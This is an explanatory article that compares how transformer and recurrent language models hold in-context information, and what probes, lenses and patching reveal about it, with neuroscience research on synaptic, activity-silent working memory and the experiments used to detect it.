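# Where language models store in-context information, and what inspection tools can see of it

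## The places a model can keep what it has just read

In-context information is what a language model has taken from its current input rather than learned in training. Suppose a model reads "Ana's code is 10, Ben's code is 20. What is Ana's code?" It can't have learned Ana's code in training, so to answer 10, it has to keep the pairing of Ana with 10 somewhere from when it reads the first clause until it answers.

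Most current language models keep a list of vectors that grows with every word they read. Many also keep fixed-size matrices that they rewrite as they read, and some train part of their own weights during reading. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Alibaba, uses the term "contextual memory" for what a model holds internally about its present input. The term excludes the parameters fixed in training and any outside documents the model can search. The stores differ in size, lifetime and how cleanly one item can be separated from another, and these differences largely determine what an engineer can learn by inspecting a running model.

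### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, then converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks the next token from those scores, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers it computes for a token along the way are called activations.

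Most language models are transformers, a design from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In a transformer, each token position has one vector that runs through the whole stack, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream carries information between layers without processing it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer's output cancels it.

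A standard layer has two parts. The feedforward part works on each position separately, while attention moves information from one position to another. So in the example, only attention can bring "Ana" and "10" together.

### Softmax attention

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. Each head multiplies a position's vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The key works like a label on a file, the value is the content of the file, and the query is the search term. The head compares the query q at the current position with the key kᵢ at every position i so far, and returns a weighted average of the values vᵢ:

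output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the width of a key, and dividing by √d keeps the dot products from growing with that width. The rest of the formula for aᵢ is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and exaggerates the gaps between them.

Suppose that at the end of the question a head's scaled scores are 4 for the position of "10" and 1 for the position of "20", and ignore all other positions. The attention weights are then about 0.95 and 0.05, so the head returns mostly the value stored at "10". To get the higher score, the key at "10" must contain some information about "Ana". A head in an earlier layer can supply it by copying information from the position of "Ana" to the position of "10".

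In a causal transformer, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values don't change once computed. The model can therefore store them for reuse in the attention cache, usually called the KV cache. Each new token adds its own keys and values at every layer.

### Slow weights and what changes during reading

The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are slow weights. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same for every text. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) distinguish them from two kinds of changing quantity, those that last only one step and the memory that a network carries to its next step. That memory is a single vector in an older recurrent network and the growing set of keys and values in a transformer. A third family of networks carries a matrix for each head, updates it at every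 token, and multiplies it by a query to get an output. Irie and Gershman call the matrix's entries fast weights because the matrix acts like a layer of weights. Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, is equivalent to this.

In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones distinguish weights, which hold information about the training data and persist, from states, which hold information about the present input and keep changing. Models that train some of their weights while reading blur this distinction, so it is safer to compare the stores by what writes them, how long they last and how the model reads them.

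| Store | What writes it | How long it lasts | How the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, including the residual stream | Every layer, for the current token | Until the model has finished with that token | Later layers at the same position apply their slow weights to it |
| Attention cache | Each attention layer, which appends keys and values | Until the session ends or the software deletes entries | A query meets every key separately |
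| Recurrent state | Each recurrent layer, which alters one matrix per head | Until decay or later writes erase it | A query multiplies the whole matrix at once |
| Weights trained during reading | A training step on the text itself | Until the software resets them or further training changes them | Like any other weights |

The attention cache keeps separate entries, so the model or an engineer can access the entry for "10" without touching the one for "20". A recurrent state combines both into the same numbers, and as Tan and colleagues note, the model can no longer retrieve individual past tokens directly. Many recent models, called hybrid models, combine the two designs. Kimi K3, a large model with public weights from July 2026, has 93 layers, 69 recurrent and 24 using attention, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

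### The resumption test

One way to separate a model's memory from its scratch work is to imagine stopping the model partway through a text and continuing on a second machine, without letting that machine reread the text. Memory is whatever an engineer must copy for the continuation to come out identical, and the rest is scratch work.

To continue a text, a transformer needs only its weights, the attention cache and the next token to process, plus the state of the random-number generator if it picks tokens at random. It doesn't need the residual vectors of earlier tokens, because later positions use only the keys and values computed from them. By the time the model reaches "What is Ana's code?", the software can already have discarded the residual vector at "10".

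Many companies' serving systems routinely move the cache between processors, because they read the prompt on one group and generate the reply on another. They split the work this way because reading is limited by arithmetic speed and generating by memory speed. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) gives the cache of Llama-3.1-70B as 320 KiB per token, or about 21 GB for a context of 64,000 tokens. Coding agents add to the load, since the whole cache has to move if the reply is generated on a different processor, even when little of the context is new. In the usage records that Yoon and Yu cite, the median step adds about 1,100 tokens to a context of 66,700.

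With a hybrid model, the system has to send both the recurrent states and the attention cache. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports measured transfer sizes for an internal hybrid with a trillion parameters: 191 MiB after 1,000 tokens, 309 MiB after 8,000 and 2,316 MiB after 128,000. These figures roughly fit a constant of about 170 MiB plus 17 MiB per thousand tokens, as one would expect from recurrent states of fixed size and a growing cache. When a new request opens with the same text as an earlier one, the system can reuse the matching portion of the attention cache and drop the rest. It can reuse a recurrent state only if the saved state ends at exactly the right length, because the system can't remove later tokens from the matrix.

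At each layer, fixed matrices compute the keys and values exactly from the residual vector, so an engineer could copy the residual vectors instead, and the test does not settle which form to use. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The rebuilt keys and values matched the cached ones in ordinary full-attention layers, and the models generated the same 30 tokens with and without a cache. Qasim and colleagues conclude that the cache carries no information beyond the residual stream. That is correct, but the text and the weights together also determine everything in the cache. The cache is still a memory because the running model uses it in place of the text.

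### How large the stores are

Take a transformer with 32 layers, a residual width of 4,096 and 8 key-value heads of width 128. These are the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a widely studied model from Meta: *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the layers, the residual width and the heads, and the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) adds the head width. The model has 32 query heads, but they share the 8 sets of keys and values in groups of four, which keeps the cache small. Each token then adds

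2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. After 10,000 tokens the cache holds about 655 million numbers, or 1.3 GB at two bytes each. At the model's limit of 131,072 tokens it holds 8.6 billion, more than the 8 billion or so weights of the model itself. With the 80 layers of the 70B model, the same formula gives the 320 KiB per token that Yoon and Yu report.

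A token's residual vector at one layer has 4,096 numbers, a sixteenth of what the cache keeps for that token. Recording the residual stream at all 32 layers would take 131,072 numbers per token, twice as many as the cache holds. A layer's keys and values can be computed from its residual vector. They total 2,048 numbers, half the vector's width, so the vector cannot in general be recovered from them.

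Now take a recurrent model with 32 layers of 32 heads, each holding a 128 by 128 matrix. Its state has

32 × 32 × 128 × 128 = 16,777,216 numbers,

and it has that many after one token or after a million. The transformer's cache reaches the same size at 256 tokens, about a page of text, and after 10,000 tokens it is 39 times larger. These are counts of numbers, not of facts. A long cache can repeat itself a great deal, and how many pairings like Ana's and Ben's fit into one matrix depends on how the model writes to it.

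### Tools for inspection

Researchers use a handful of standard tools on all of these stores, though they developed most of them on the residual stream.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether the right answer is 10 or 20, from a vector h of a model's internal activations. The usual linear probe takes the dot product of h and learned weights w, adds a constant b, and uses the sigmoid function σ to convert the result into a probability, σ(w·h + b).

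A lens turns an internal vector into a ranked list of vocabulary words. The best known is the logit lens, which *CBMAS* (2026) traces to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the matrix that the model normally uses only after its last layer.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few components drawn from a much larger learned set. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels. Researchers hope that each component will correspond to one recognizable concept.

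Patching means replacing an internal quantity in one run with the same quantity from another run and watching the output. For example, a researcher could run the model on the original text and on a text where Ana's code is 30, copy part of the second run into the first, and see whether the answer changes to 30. Steering means shifting the output by adding a chosen direction to an internal vector. Researchers often get the direction by subtracting the average vector under one condition from the average under another, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) explains.

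### Three senses of "seeing" a memory

Seeing what a model remembers can mean capturing the numbers, decoding them, or showing that the model uses them. Capturing is an engineering task, and the resumption test determines what to record. With a complete capture, someone can restart the computation without understanding any of it. Decoding means working out from the captured numbers that Ana goes with 10. Showing use means establishing that the model's answer depends on the numbers the researcher decoded the pairing from.

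A probe can sometimes find the right answer in a model's activations even when the model answers wrongly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models a task much like the one about Ana and Ben. The prompt contained "KEY1 = [apple]", filler text, "KEY2 = [banana]", more filler, and a question about KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20% of the time. On trials where it named the wrong candidate, a linear probe on its final layer still identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 39%. Karim and colleagues infer that the model had encoded the answer but failed to use it.

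When a probe recovers the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, the model has not necessarily lost information on the way to its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) show this with a small counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose the score for "10" is always 0, while the score for "20" is −2 when 10 is right and −1 when 20 is right. The model always answers 10, but the correct answer can still be read from the score for "20". In a fully trained model, Pythia-1.4B, they found that a decoder of the internal vector had no detectable advantage over a decoder of the output scores on the trials that the model got wrong. The comparison used only 20 training examples per answer, so it does not settle where the failure occurs.

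Testing whether a model uses the information a probe decodes requires an intervention. In the same model, Ravulapalli and Chadha steered the internal vector toward whatever answer the probe had decoded, and accuracy rose from 32% to 75%. This shows that the output responds to the added direction, but not that the undisturbed model relies on it. Removing information is a more direct test of reliance. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports such a test on small models that process nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, a distance, and which bracket was open at the top of the stack. Erasing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, while blocking attention to the top bracket ruined it. The contrast is large, although the interventions differ somewhat, since one erases directions in a vector and the other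 cuts a connection.

Probes can also fail at positions that affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Patching certain positions in the middle layers changed the models' counts, even though probes could recover little about the count from those positions. A failed probe therefore does not show that the information is absent. A patch that changes the answer also does not show that the position holds the count, because the position may only pass along an intermediate signal.

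## How synapses can hold a memory while neurons are quiet

Neuroscientists also have to find where a system keeps recent information. They can record when neurons fire, but a brain may hold information in places those recordings miss. They study this problem mostly through working memory, the ability to keep a few items in mind for several seconds and use them. In a typical test, a monkey sees a cue, waits a few seconds, and then responds according to what it saw, so its brain has to keep information about the cue during the delay.

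In one of the two main proposals, neurons that excite one another keep firing until the response. In the other, a burst of firing temporarily strengthens some synapses, the junctions between neurons, and the pattern of strengths is the memory. A copy of this second kind of memory would have to include the state of the synapses to pass the resumption test, because the firing could have returned to normal by the time someone made the copy.

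### Persistent firing in attractor networks

Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, start firing faster when the cue appears and continue until the animal responds. Different cues activate different neurons. A single neuron's response to an input fades within tens of milliseconds, so a group of neurons can only keep firing for seconds if its members keep exciting each other.

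Mejías, Wang and Pasternak (2022), in *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex*, give a simple equation for the average firing rate R of a network of connected brain areas:

R = φ((J + G)R + I)

J is the average strength of the connections within an area, G is the strength of the connections between areas, I is a constant background input, and φ is an S-shaped curve that converts total input into a firing rate. When J + G is small, the equation's only stable solution is a low firing rate, but when J + G is large enough, a high rate is also stable. A stable state is called an attractor because the network returns to it after a small disturbance. A brief cue can push the network from the low state to the high one, where it stays after the cue ends.

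Since J and G add up, connections between areas can make up for weak connections within them. In the detailed model, which has 30 areas of the macaque cortex, an isolated area needs a local strength above 0.4655 to keep itself firing. Mejías and colleagues set the highest local strength to 0.42, and firing still persisted across frontal, temporal and parietal areas once they connected the network.

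To model memory for a continuous quantity such as a location, researchers often use a "bump attractor" network. Neurons that prefer neighboring locations excite each other while inhibition spreads more widely, which sustains a single bump of activity whose position represents the remembered location. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* notes that such networks reproduce many properties of prefrontal neurons, and that animals make more errors on trials where persistent firing is weaker. That supports the first proposal, though a lapse of attention could cause both the weak firing and the error. *'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex*, a review by Stokes (2015), describes other recordings in which the firing lapses during the delay but the animal still answers correctly.

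### The synaptic model

Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks published the best-known model of the second proposal in *Synaptic theory of working memory* (2008). The model relies on two short-lived effects of a spike, the electrical pulse that a neuron sends when it fires. When a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse releases some of its chemical transmitter, which leaves less for the next spike. This effect is called depression. Calcium also flows into the sending side of the synapse, which makes the next spike release a larger share of the transmitter that is left. This is called facilitation.

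The model has a variable for each. The utilization variable u is the fraction of the available transmitter that a spike releases, and it follows the calcium level. The resource variable x is the fraction of the full supply that is available. Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues (2022), in *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity*, rebuilt the model and give its equations:

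du/dt = (U − u)/τ_f + U(1 − u) Σ δ(t − t_s)

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_d − u x Σ δ(t − t_s)

The sending neuron fires at times t_s, and δ turns each spike into an instant jump. Between spikes, only the first term of each equation applies, so u falls back toward its baseline U and x rises back toward 1. At each spike, u increases by U(1 − u), while x decreases by the amount released, ux. The strength of the synapse at any moment is J·u·x, where J is a long-term strength that doesn't change during the task.

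Both the original model and the rebuilt one use a facilitation time constant τ_f of 1.5 seconds and a depression time constant τ_d of 0.2 seconds. *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans* (Pals, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) traces these values to measurements in ferrets and takes the baseline U = 0.2 from the original model.

With that baseline, each spike in a fast burst shrinks 1 − u by a fifth. Six spikes raise u from 0.2 to about 0.8 and use up nearly all of the transmitter. After the burst,

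u(t) = 0.2 + 0.6 e^(−t/1.5) and x(t) = 1 − e^(−t/0.2),

with t in seconds. The table follows one such synapse and compares its strength with the resting value.

| Time after the burst | u | x | u·x | Strength relative to rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 s | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 s | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| 1 s | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 3 s | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
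| 5 s | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.1 |

Right after the burst, the synapse is depleted of transmitter. Within half a second, the transmitter has mostly recovered but calcium is still elevated, so the synapse is almost three times as strong as at rest. If transmitter recovered more slowly than calcium cleared (τ_d > τ_f), the burst would mainly weaken the synapse.

### Reading a silent memory

Tiddia and colleagues simulated 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons. The excitatory neurons included five groups of 800, each representing one possible item, and the connections within each group had a high J to imitate earlier learning. To load an item, they applied an extra current to its group for 350 milliseconds. With a low background input, the group then went back to firing at about its normal rate.

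To bring the item back, they sent the same input to every excitatory neuron. The input contained no information about the item, but only the loaded group responded, with a nearly simultaneous burst. The synapses within that group were still facilitated, so each spike set off more spikes than it would have elsewhere, and the group drove the inhibitory neurons hard enough to silence the other groups. The burst soon ended because it drained x, but it also raised u again, so reading the memory refreshed it.

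With somewhat higher background input, the same network refreshed the memory without any outside signal, as the loaded group produced a burst about every 300 milliseconds. Raising the input again made the group fire continuously. One circuit can therefore hold a memory through both synaptic facilitation and persistent firing. Facilitation strengthens the excitatory connections that sustain firing, and the firing keeps those synapses facilitated. *Persistent Activity in Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses* (Barak and Tsodyks, 2007) had already shown that the mix of facilitation and depression changes how attractor states emerge.

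When Tiddia and colleagues loaded several items, the groups took turns bursting. Each added item lengthened the wait between one group's bursts, so u fell further before the next refresh. The network held three items but couldn't keep up the regular bursts with four. It held four when they raised τ_f to 2 seconds, and all five at 3 seconds. It couldn't load two items at once, because the groups suppress each other.

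### How long a silent memory lasts

Suppose a memory stays readable as long as u is above some threshold u*. If the burst leaves u at u₀, the memory lasts

t = τ_f ln((u₀ − U)/(u* − U)).

With u₀ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.4, that comes to 1.6 seconds, and with a threshold of 0.3 it is 2.7 seconds. The true threshold depends on the rest of the network. Because the time grows with the logarithm of the rise in u, a burst strong enough to double that rise, where there is room to do so, adds only about one second. Stokes gives a similar window, roughly 2 seconds, and infers that longer storage needs periodic refreshing. A network with these constants would have to reactivate each item every second or two.

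Pals and colleagues tested whether the mechanism could explain human performance. Their model had to remember the angle of a striped pattern and judge whether a later pattern was rotated clockwise or counterclockwise from it. The model matched people's answers only when τ_f was at least a second and τ_d no more than 300 milliseconds. In one task, people saw two patterns and then learned which one they would need. The model refreshed the needed one with a 20-millisecond pulse to every neuron in the group that stored it. When an irrelevant image later stimulated both groups, the refreshed angle briefly stood out in the activity, while the other angle appeared only half as strongly as the image. Pals and colleagues conclude that the brain doesn't need to actively delete the unwanted item, since it would fade without a refresh.

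Slower changes in synapses could stretch these limits. Grover and Heintschel (2026), in *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory*, describe an extension of the 2008 model by two of its creators. It adds augmentation, a strengthening of synapses that builds up slowly as neurons fire and lasts for tens of seconds. Items that arrived earlier have stronger synapses because they have gone through more bursts, so the strengths also record the order of a new list. Without augmentation, the network soon holds every item equally and loses the order. Grover and Heintschel note that the extension is conceptual and not based on particular neural recordings.

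It is less clear what makes neurons start firing again from a silent trace without a deliberate signal. *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory* (2026) calls this an unanswered question and uses a minimal network to examine whether the synapses' state when the silence begins already determines what happens next.

### The energy argument

The brain accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use. Stokes cites estimates that spikes use 47% of the brain's energy, that the effects of the main excitatory transmitter on receiving neurons use another 34%, and that fewer than 1% of neurons can be active at once. If working memory is in nearly constant use, storing information without extra spikes would save a good deal of energy.

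The energy argument for silent storage is weaker when a memory has to last, because neurons must fire in bursts to refresh it. In simulations by Tiddia and colleagues, self-refreshing bursts raised the loaded group's firing rate by about 4 spikes per second, compared with about 7 for continuous firing. By this measure, refreshing takes more than half as much energy as continuous firing. Stokes also concedes that persistent firing could use less energy if fewer active neurons carried the code. Saving energy is a reason to expect silent storage, but we can't conclude from it that brains store memories this way.

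### New associations and fast Hebbian plasticity

A more basic limit of facilitation is that a burst strengthens all of a neuron's outgoing synapses alike, because the variables u and x depend only on the sending neuron's spikes. A network of 1,000 neurons can have up to a million connections, but facilitation can set only 1,000 values of u.

If a brain has one group of neurons each for Ana, Ben, 10 and 20, and hears Ana's code and then Ben's, all four groups end up with facilitated synapses. The brain could tell that it had recently come across these four items, but if Ana's group was no more strongly connected to 10 than to 20 beforehand, it still isn't. *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation* (Fiebig and Lansner, 2017) makes the general objection that facilitation can reactivate groups formed by earlier learning but can't encode a new association.

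They propose fast Hebbian plasticity instead, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. In their model, the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j follows

log(p_ij / (p_i p_j)),

where p_i and p_j are running averages of each neuron's activity and p_ij is a running average of their joint activity. If each is active 10% of the time, chance alone would make them coincide 1% of the time. If they coincide 5% of the time, the ratio is 5, its logarithm is positive, and the connection becomes excitatory. Neurons that coincide less often than chance come to inhibit each other. Because the rule treats each connection separately, it can link Ana to 10 and Ben to 20, much as the writes to a fast-weight matrix do.

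Fiebig and Lansner had a network of 5,760 excitatory neurons learn 12 patterns, each standing for a word and lasting one second. The network recalled the list about as well as people do and, like them, did better on the first and last words. It reactivated the words in short bursts, so Hebbian storage can also leave neurons quiet much of the time.

The biological evidence for such fast changes is partial. *Neural mechanisms of attending to items in working memory* cites experiments in which 25 spikes over half a second were enough to start short-term Hebbian plasticity, which could last up to 15 minutes. That is more than long enough to span a working-memory delay, but old associations could also linger and interfere. *An Indexing Theory for Working Memory Based on Fast Hebbian Plasticity* proposes that the same kind of plasticity links prefrontal neurons to long-term memories elsewhere in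 the brain, but describes fast changes in those long-range connections as still a prediction.

### Dopamine and the choice between the two

In the network of Tiddia and colleagues, the background input determines whether a memory is silent or active. Froudist-Walsh, Bliss and colleagues (2021) suggest in *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* that dopamine could do this in the brain. They measured the density of one type of dopamine receptor across 109 areas of the macaque cortex and built the results into a model of 40 connected areas. With a medium level of dopamine in the model, a cue set off firing that lasted through the delay. At least three experiments had looked for such firing in each of 19 areas, and the model matched the recordings in 18 of them.

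With too little or too much dopamine, the firing died out after the cue. Froudist-Walsh and colleagues had built facilitation into the model's synapses, using the 2008 settings, and a neutral stimulus to the silent network briefly brought back activity specific to the cue. Most of the trace lay in connections from sensory areas to frontal and parietal ones. Recall still worked when only neurons outside the frontal and parietal network had facilitating synapses, but failed when only neurons inside it did. Searching only the prefrontal cortex for silent memories could therefore miss the synapses that hold most of the trace.

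The persistent firing at medium dopamine continued when a second, irrelevant stimulus appeared during the delay. In the silent mode, the neutral stimulus brought back this distractor, probably because the distractor's trace was the most recent and had decayed the least. Synaptic storage does not always have this weakness. Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, trained artificial networks with and without short-term plasticity, and both kinds kept their memories despite distractors.

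Fewer experiments interfere with facilitation itself. *Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation* reports one in which rats had to learn to connect a signal with an event that came after a gap. Facilitation in the prefrontal cortex depends on a protein called Syt7, and reducing Syt7 there impaired this learning. Earlier work had found a similar deficit after suppressing persistent firing during the gap. Facilitation may therefore matter because it helps neurons keep firing, and the result doesn't show whether it also stores the memory while they are quiet.

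### Using and changing a stored item

Some tasks require a person to change what they remember, for example by mentally rotating a shape or reversing a list. In the 2008 model, a memory can't be changed like this while it is silent. Without spikes, u and x can only drift back to their resting values, so the network has to make the neurons that represent the item fire again, transform the item, and then store the result.

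Brain recordings in people fit this division of labor, though they don't test it directly. Stokes describes a signal at the scalp that appears while people hold a new search target in mind and weakens when they use the same target for several trials in a row. Stokes suggests that the memory may move into a silent form as the target becomes familiar.

Comparing a stored item with a new one is easier, because the new item supplies the spikes. In Pals and colleagues' model, the second pattern drives both a sensory group and a memory group. The sensory group represents only the new angle, while facilitated synapses in the memory group briefly pull that group's activity toward the old angle. The difference between the two groups indicates which way the pattern has turned.

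## How neuroscientists have tested for silent memories

Electrodes in the brain pick up spikes, and sensors at the scalp pick up the combined signals of many neurons, but neither measures synaptic strength. If one neuron tends to fire just after another, that is indirect evidence of a connection, but in a study that Stokes cites, only about 1–2% of recorded pairs had a measurable connection. With a few neurons per recording, researchers had almost no such pairs to analyze.

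Neuroscientists looked for gaps, periods when a decoder (a probe trained on brain recordings) couldn't recover the remembered item even though the person or animal later answered correctly. In one experiment that Stokes describes, monkeys had to remember one location while attending to another for part of the delay. Activity specific to the remembered location disappeared during the extra task, even on trials the monkeys got right, and returned when that task ended. The memory survived the gap, but possibly in activity that the electrodes missed.

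### The perturbation method

To study a gap, researchers disturb the brain during it with a neutral input, such as a bright image or a magnetic pulse, and try to decode the remembered item from the response. The input is the same on every trial, so any difference in the response that goes with the remembered item must come from the brain's state. Researchers call this "pinging" the brain, after sonar, which maps an unseen seabed from the echoes of a known sound. The uniform input that brought back an item in the synaptic model was also a ping.

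Stokes had already seen such an effect in monkeys, whose prefrontal response to an irrelevant image depended on what they were remembering. But the monkeys had also just seen different things, and that difference alone might have explained the response. Later experiments therefore presented people with two items but made only one necessary for the task.

### Reviving an item with a magnetic pulse

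Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, had people remember two items, each from a different category (words, faces or directions of motion). A cue indicated which item would be tested first. After that test, a second cue indicated which item would be tested next, with either item equally likely. People therefore had to remember the uncued item until the second cue, in case it was tested.

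In brain scans, evidence for the uncued item fell to the same level as evidence for the category missing from the trial. When the second cue called for that item, the evidence rose again and people answered accurately. Rose and colleagues then switched to EEG, which records electrical signals at the scalp, and stimulated the brain with a single magnetic pulse two to three seconds after the first cue. By then they could no longer decode the uncued item. Across 18 sessions and 2,952 trials, it briefly became decodable again after the pulse. The effect was larger when they aimed the pulse at a region specialized in the item's category, but it also appeared when they aimed elsewhere.

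With a new group of people, they also gave a pulse after the second cue, when the uncued item no longer mattered, and the pulse did not revive it. The statistical evidence is moderate. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favored a revival by 3.6 to 1 in the earlier experiment and 9.8 to 1 in this one. After the second cue, they favored no revival by 3.4 to 1. Fulvio and Postle (2020) point out that people had also held the item for longer by then. Their follow-up, *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, attributes the difference to the item's relevance.

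The decoders identified only categories, so the pulse might have revived faces in general rather than a particular face. In a final experiment, Rose and colleagues sometimes used the uncued item as a wrong answer in the test. People accepted it more often after a pulse, but only while they might still need it. This makes it more likely that the pulse revived the specific item.

### Pinging with an image

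*Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour* (Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, 2017) used an image as the ping. Thirty people saw two striped patterns at random angles, and a cue then showed which one they would need. Later in the delay, an irrelevant high-contrast image appeared. To decode an angle, Wolff and colleagues compared the EEG on each trial with average recordings for other angles. If the EEG contains information about the angle, recordings for nearby angles should be more alike than those for distant angles.

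The researchers could decode the angle of the needed pattern from 148 to 398 milliseconds after the ping. They found no trace of the other pattern, which people had seen at the same moment and could now forget. The response to the ping therefore did not just reflect what people had recently seen.

In a second experiment, 19 people had to remember both patterns and knew which would be tested first. The angle tested first stayed decodable until the end of the recording that followed the patterns, while decoding of the other fell to chance after about half a second. The ping made both decodable, though the signal for the angle tested later was weaker. People tended to answer more accurately on trials where the ping revealed the relevant angle more clearly.

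The ping did not bring back the original activity. Decoders trained on activity recorded while people looked at the patterns failed on the response to the ping, and vice versa. In another 20 people, a ping up to half a second before the test made no detectable difference to accuracy. Wolff and colleagues conclude that the ping exposes a hidden state without changing the memory. The magnetic pulse did change people's answers, so the two methods may act on the memory differently.

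### Remembering a target that nobody saw

Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, looked for a gap without using a ping. They flashed a square at one of 20 positions, then showed a second image that often kept people from noticing the square. After 2.5 to 4 seconds, people chose a position, guessing if necessary, and rated how well they had seen the square. When they rated it as unseen, 17 people picked its exact position 22% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. After the full four seconds, they were still right 21% of the time.

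Magnetic recordings at the scalp carried the position of an unseen square for about half a second, but not during the rest of the delay. Two results count against the ordinary explanations for correct answers on unseen trials, which are that people might have glimpsed some squares and rated them wrongly, or might have guessed at once and consciously remembered the guess. First, certain brain rhythms weakened for the whole delay when people saw the square, but not on unseen trials, even correct ones. Second, an early guess should have made the chosen position decodable during the delay, but it became decodable only around the time of the response. However, there were few correct unseen trials, and those contained a faint, statistically insignificant trace of the position during the delay.

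Trübutschek and colleagues reproduced the main pattern with the synaptic model. When the second image was weak, the simulated memory reactivated by itself during the delay. When it was strong, the network stayed quiet until a uniform signal at the end brought back the position, with some errors. The fit has two weaknesses. They set the synaptic decay time to 4 seconds, well above the 1.5 seconds of the 2008 model. In a second experiment with 21 people, accuracy on unseen squares was about the same after four seconds as with no delay, whereas a fading synaptic trace should have lowered it somewhat.

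### Hundreds of neurons on a single trial

Scalp recordings can't show whether individual neurons stop firing. Earlier electrode studies couldn't show this either, because they recorded a few neurons at a time and averaged over many trials. If neurons stop firing at different moments on different trials, the average looks steady even when the firing isn't steady on any single trial. Newer probes record hundreds of neurons at once, so researchers can follow a memory through the delay in a single trial.

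In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,225 units in the prefrontal cortex of three monkeys. A unit is one neuron, or a few that the probe can't separate. The monkeys saw a cue at one of eight locations, waited about 1.5 seconds and then looked toward that location. At each moment, a classifier used the firing rates to choose between the cued location and the opposite one.

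Averaged over trials, the classifier beat chance throughout the delay. On single trials, its confidence repeatedly fell to chance and recovered. Panichello and colleagues call the informative periods On states and the lapses Off states. On states lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and Off states 146. To check that the lapses were real, they labeled the states using half of the neurons and tested the other half. The cue's location explained 8.2% of the variation in those neurons' firing rates during On states, but only 0.7% during Off states. The neurons still fired during Off states, but only at their spontaneous rate.

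Panichello and colleagues then looked for the memory in the connections between neurons. They had about 52,000 pairs of neurons per session, so even a yield of 1–2% gave them enough to analyze. They found 12,740 cases in which two neurons tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of each other. Which neurons were linked in this way depended on the remembered location, even during Off states. Two neurons that had both responded to a cue were linked 2.5 times as often as expected by chance. This is what the synaptic model predicts. They conclude that intermittent firing and synaptic storage work together.

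The evidence for the synaptic part is still indirect, because the connections were inferred from spike timing. Oddly, these connections also did not depend reliably on the location during On states (p = 0.13). Strengthened synapses should persist when firing resumes, although the extra firing may make them harder to detect.

Christos Constantinidis and colleagues used similar probes on two monkeys in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025) but emphasized different findings. They first tested whether the whole population ever goes quiet. In one example with 253 units, total firing on a single trial was significantly above its earlier level in 57 of 60 successive 50-millisecond windows. They also compared the longest pauses among neurons that preferred the same location with the pauses that remained after mixing neurons from different trials, which would break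 up any shared pauses. They found no shared silence beyond chance, and the firing was more regular than chance, with some neurons active while others paused.

A classifier nevertheless found Off states in these monkeys too. The neurons' preference for particular locations, measured as the height of the peak in their firing, shrank by 78%. This is close to the result of Panichello and colleagues. Explained variance depends on the square of the peak's height, so if the noise stays the same, the fall they found from 8.2% to 0.7% means that the peak shrank by at least 70%. The two groups seem to have recorded much the same lapses, but Panichello and colleagues emphasize how much information disappears from firing rates, while Constantinidis and colleagues emphasize that the population keeps firing and retains some of it.

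### Activity that a decoder misses

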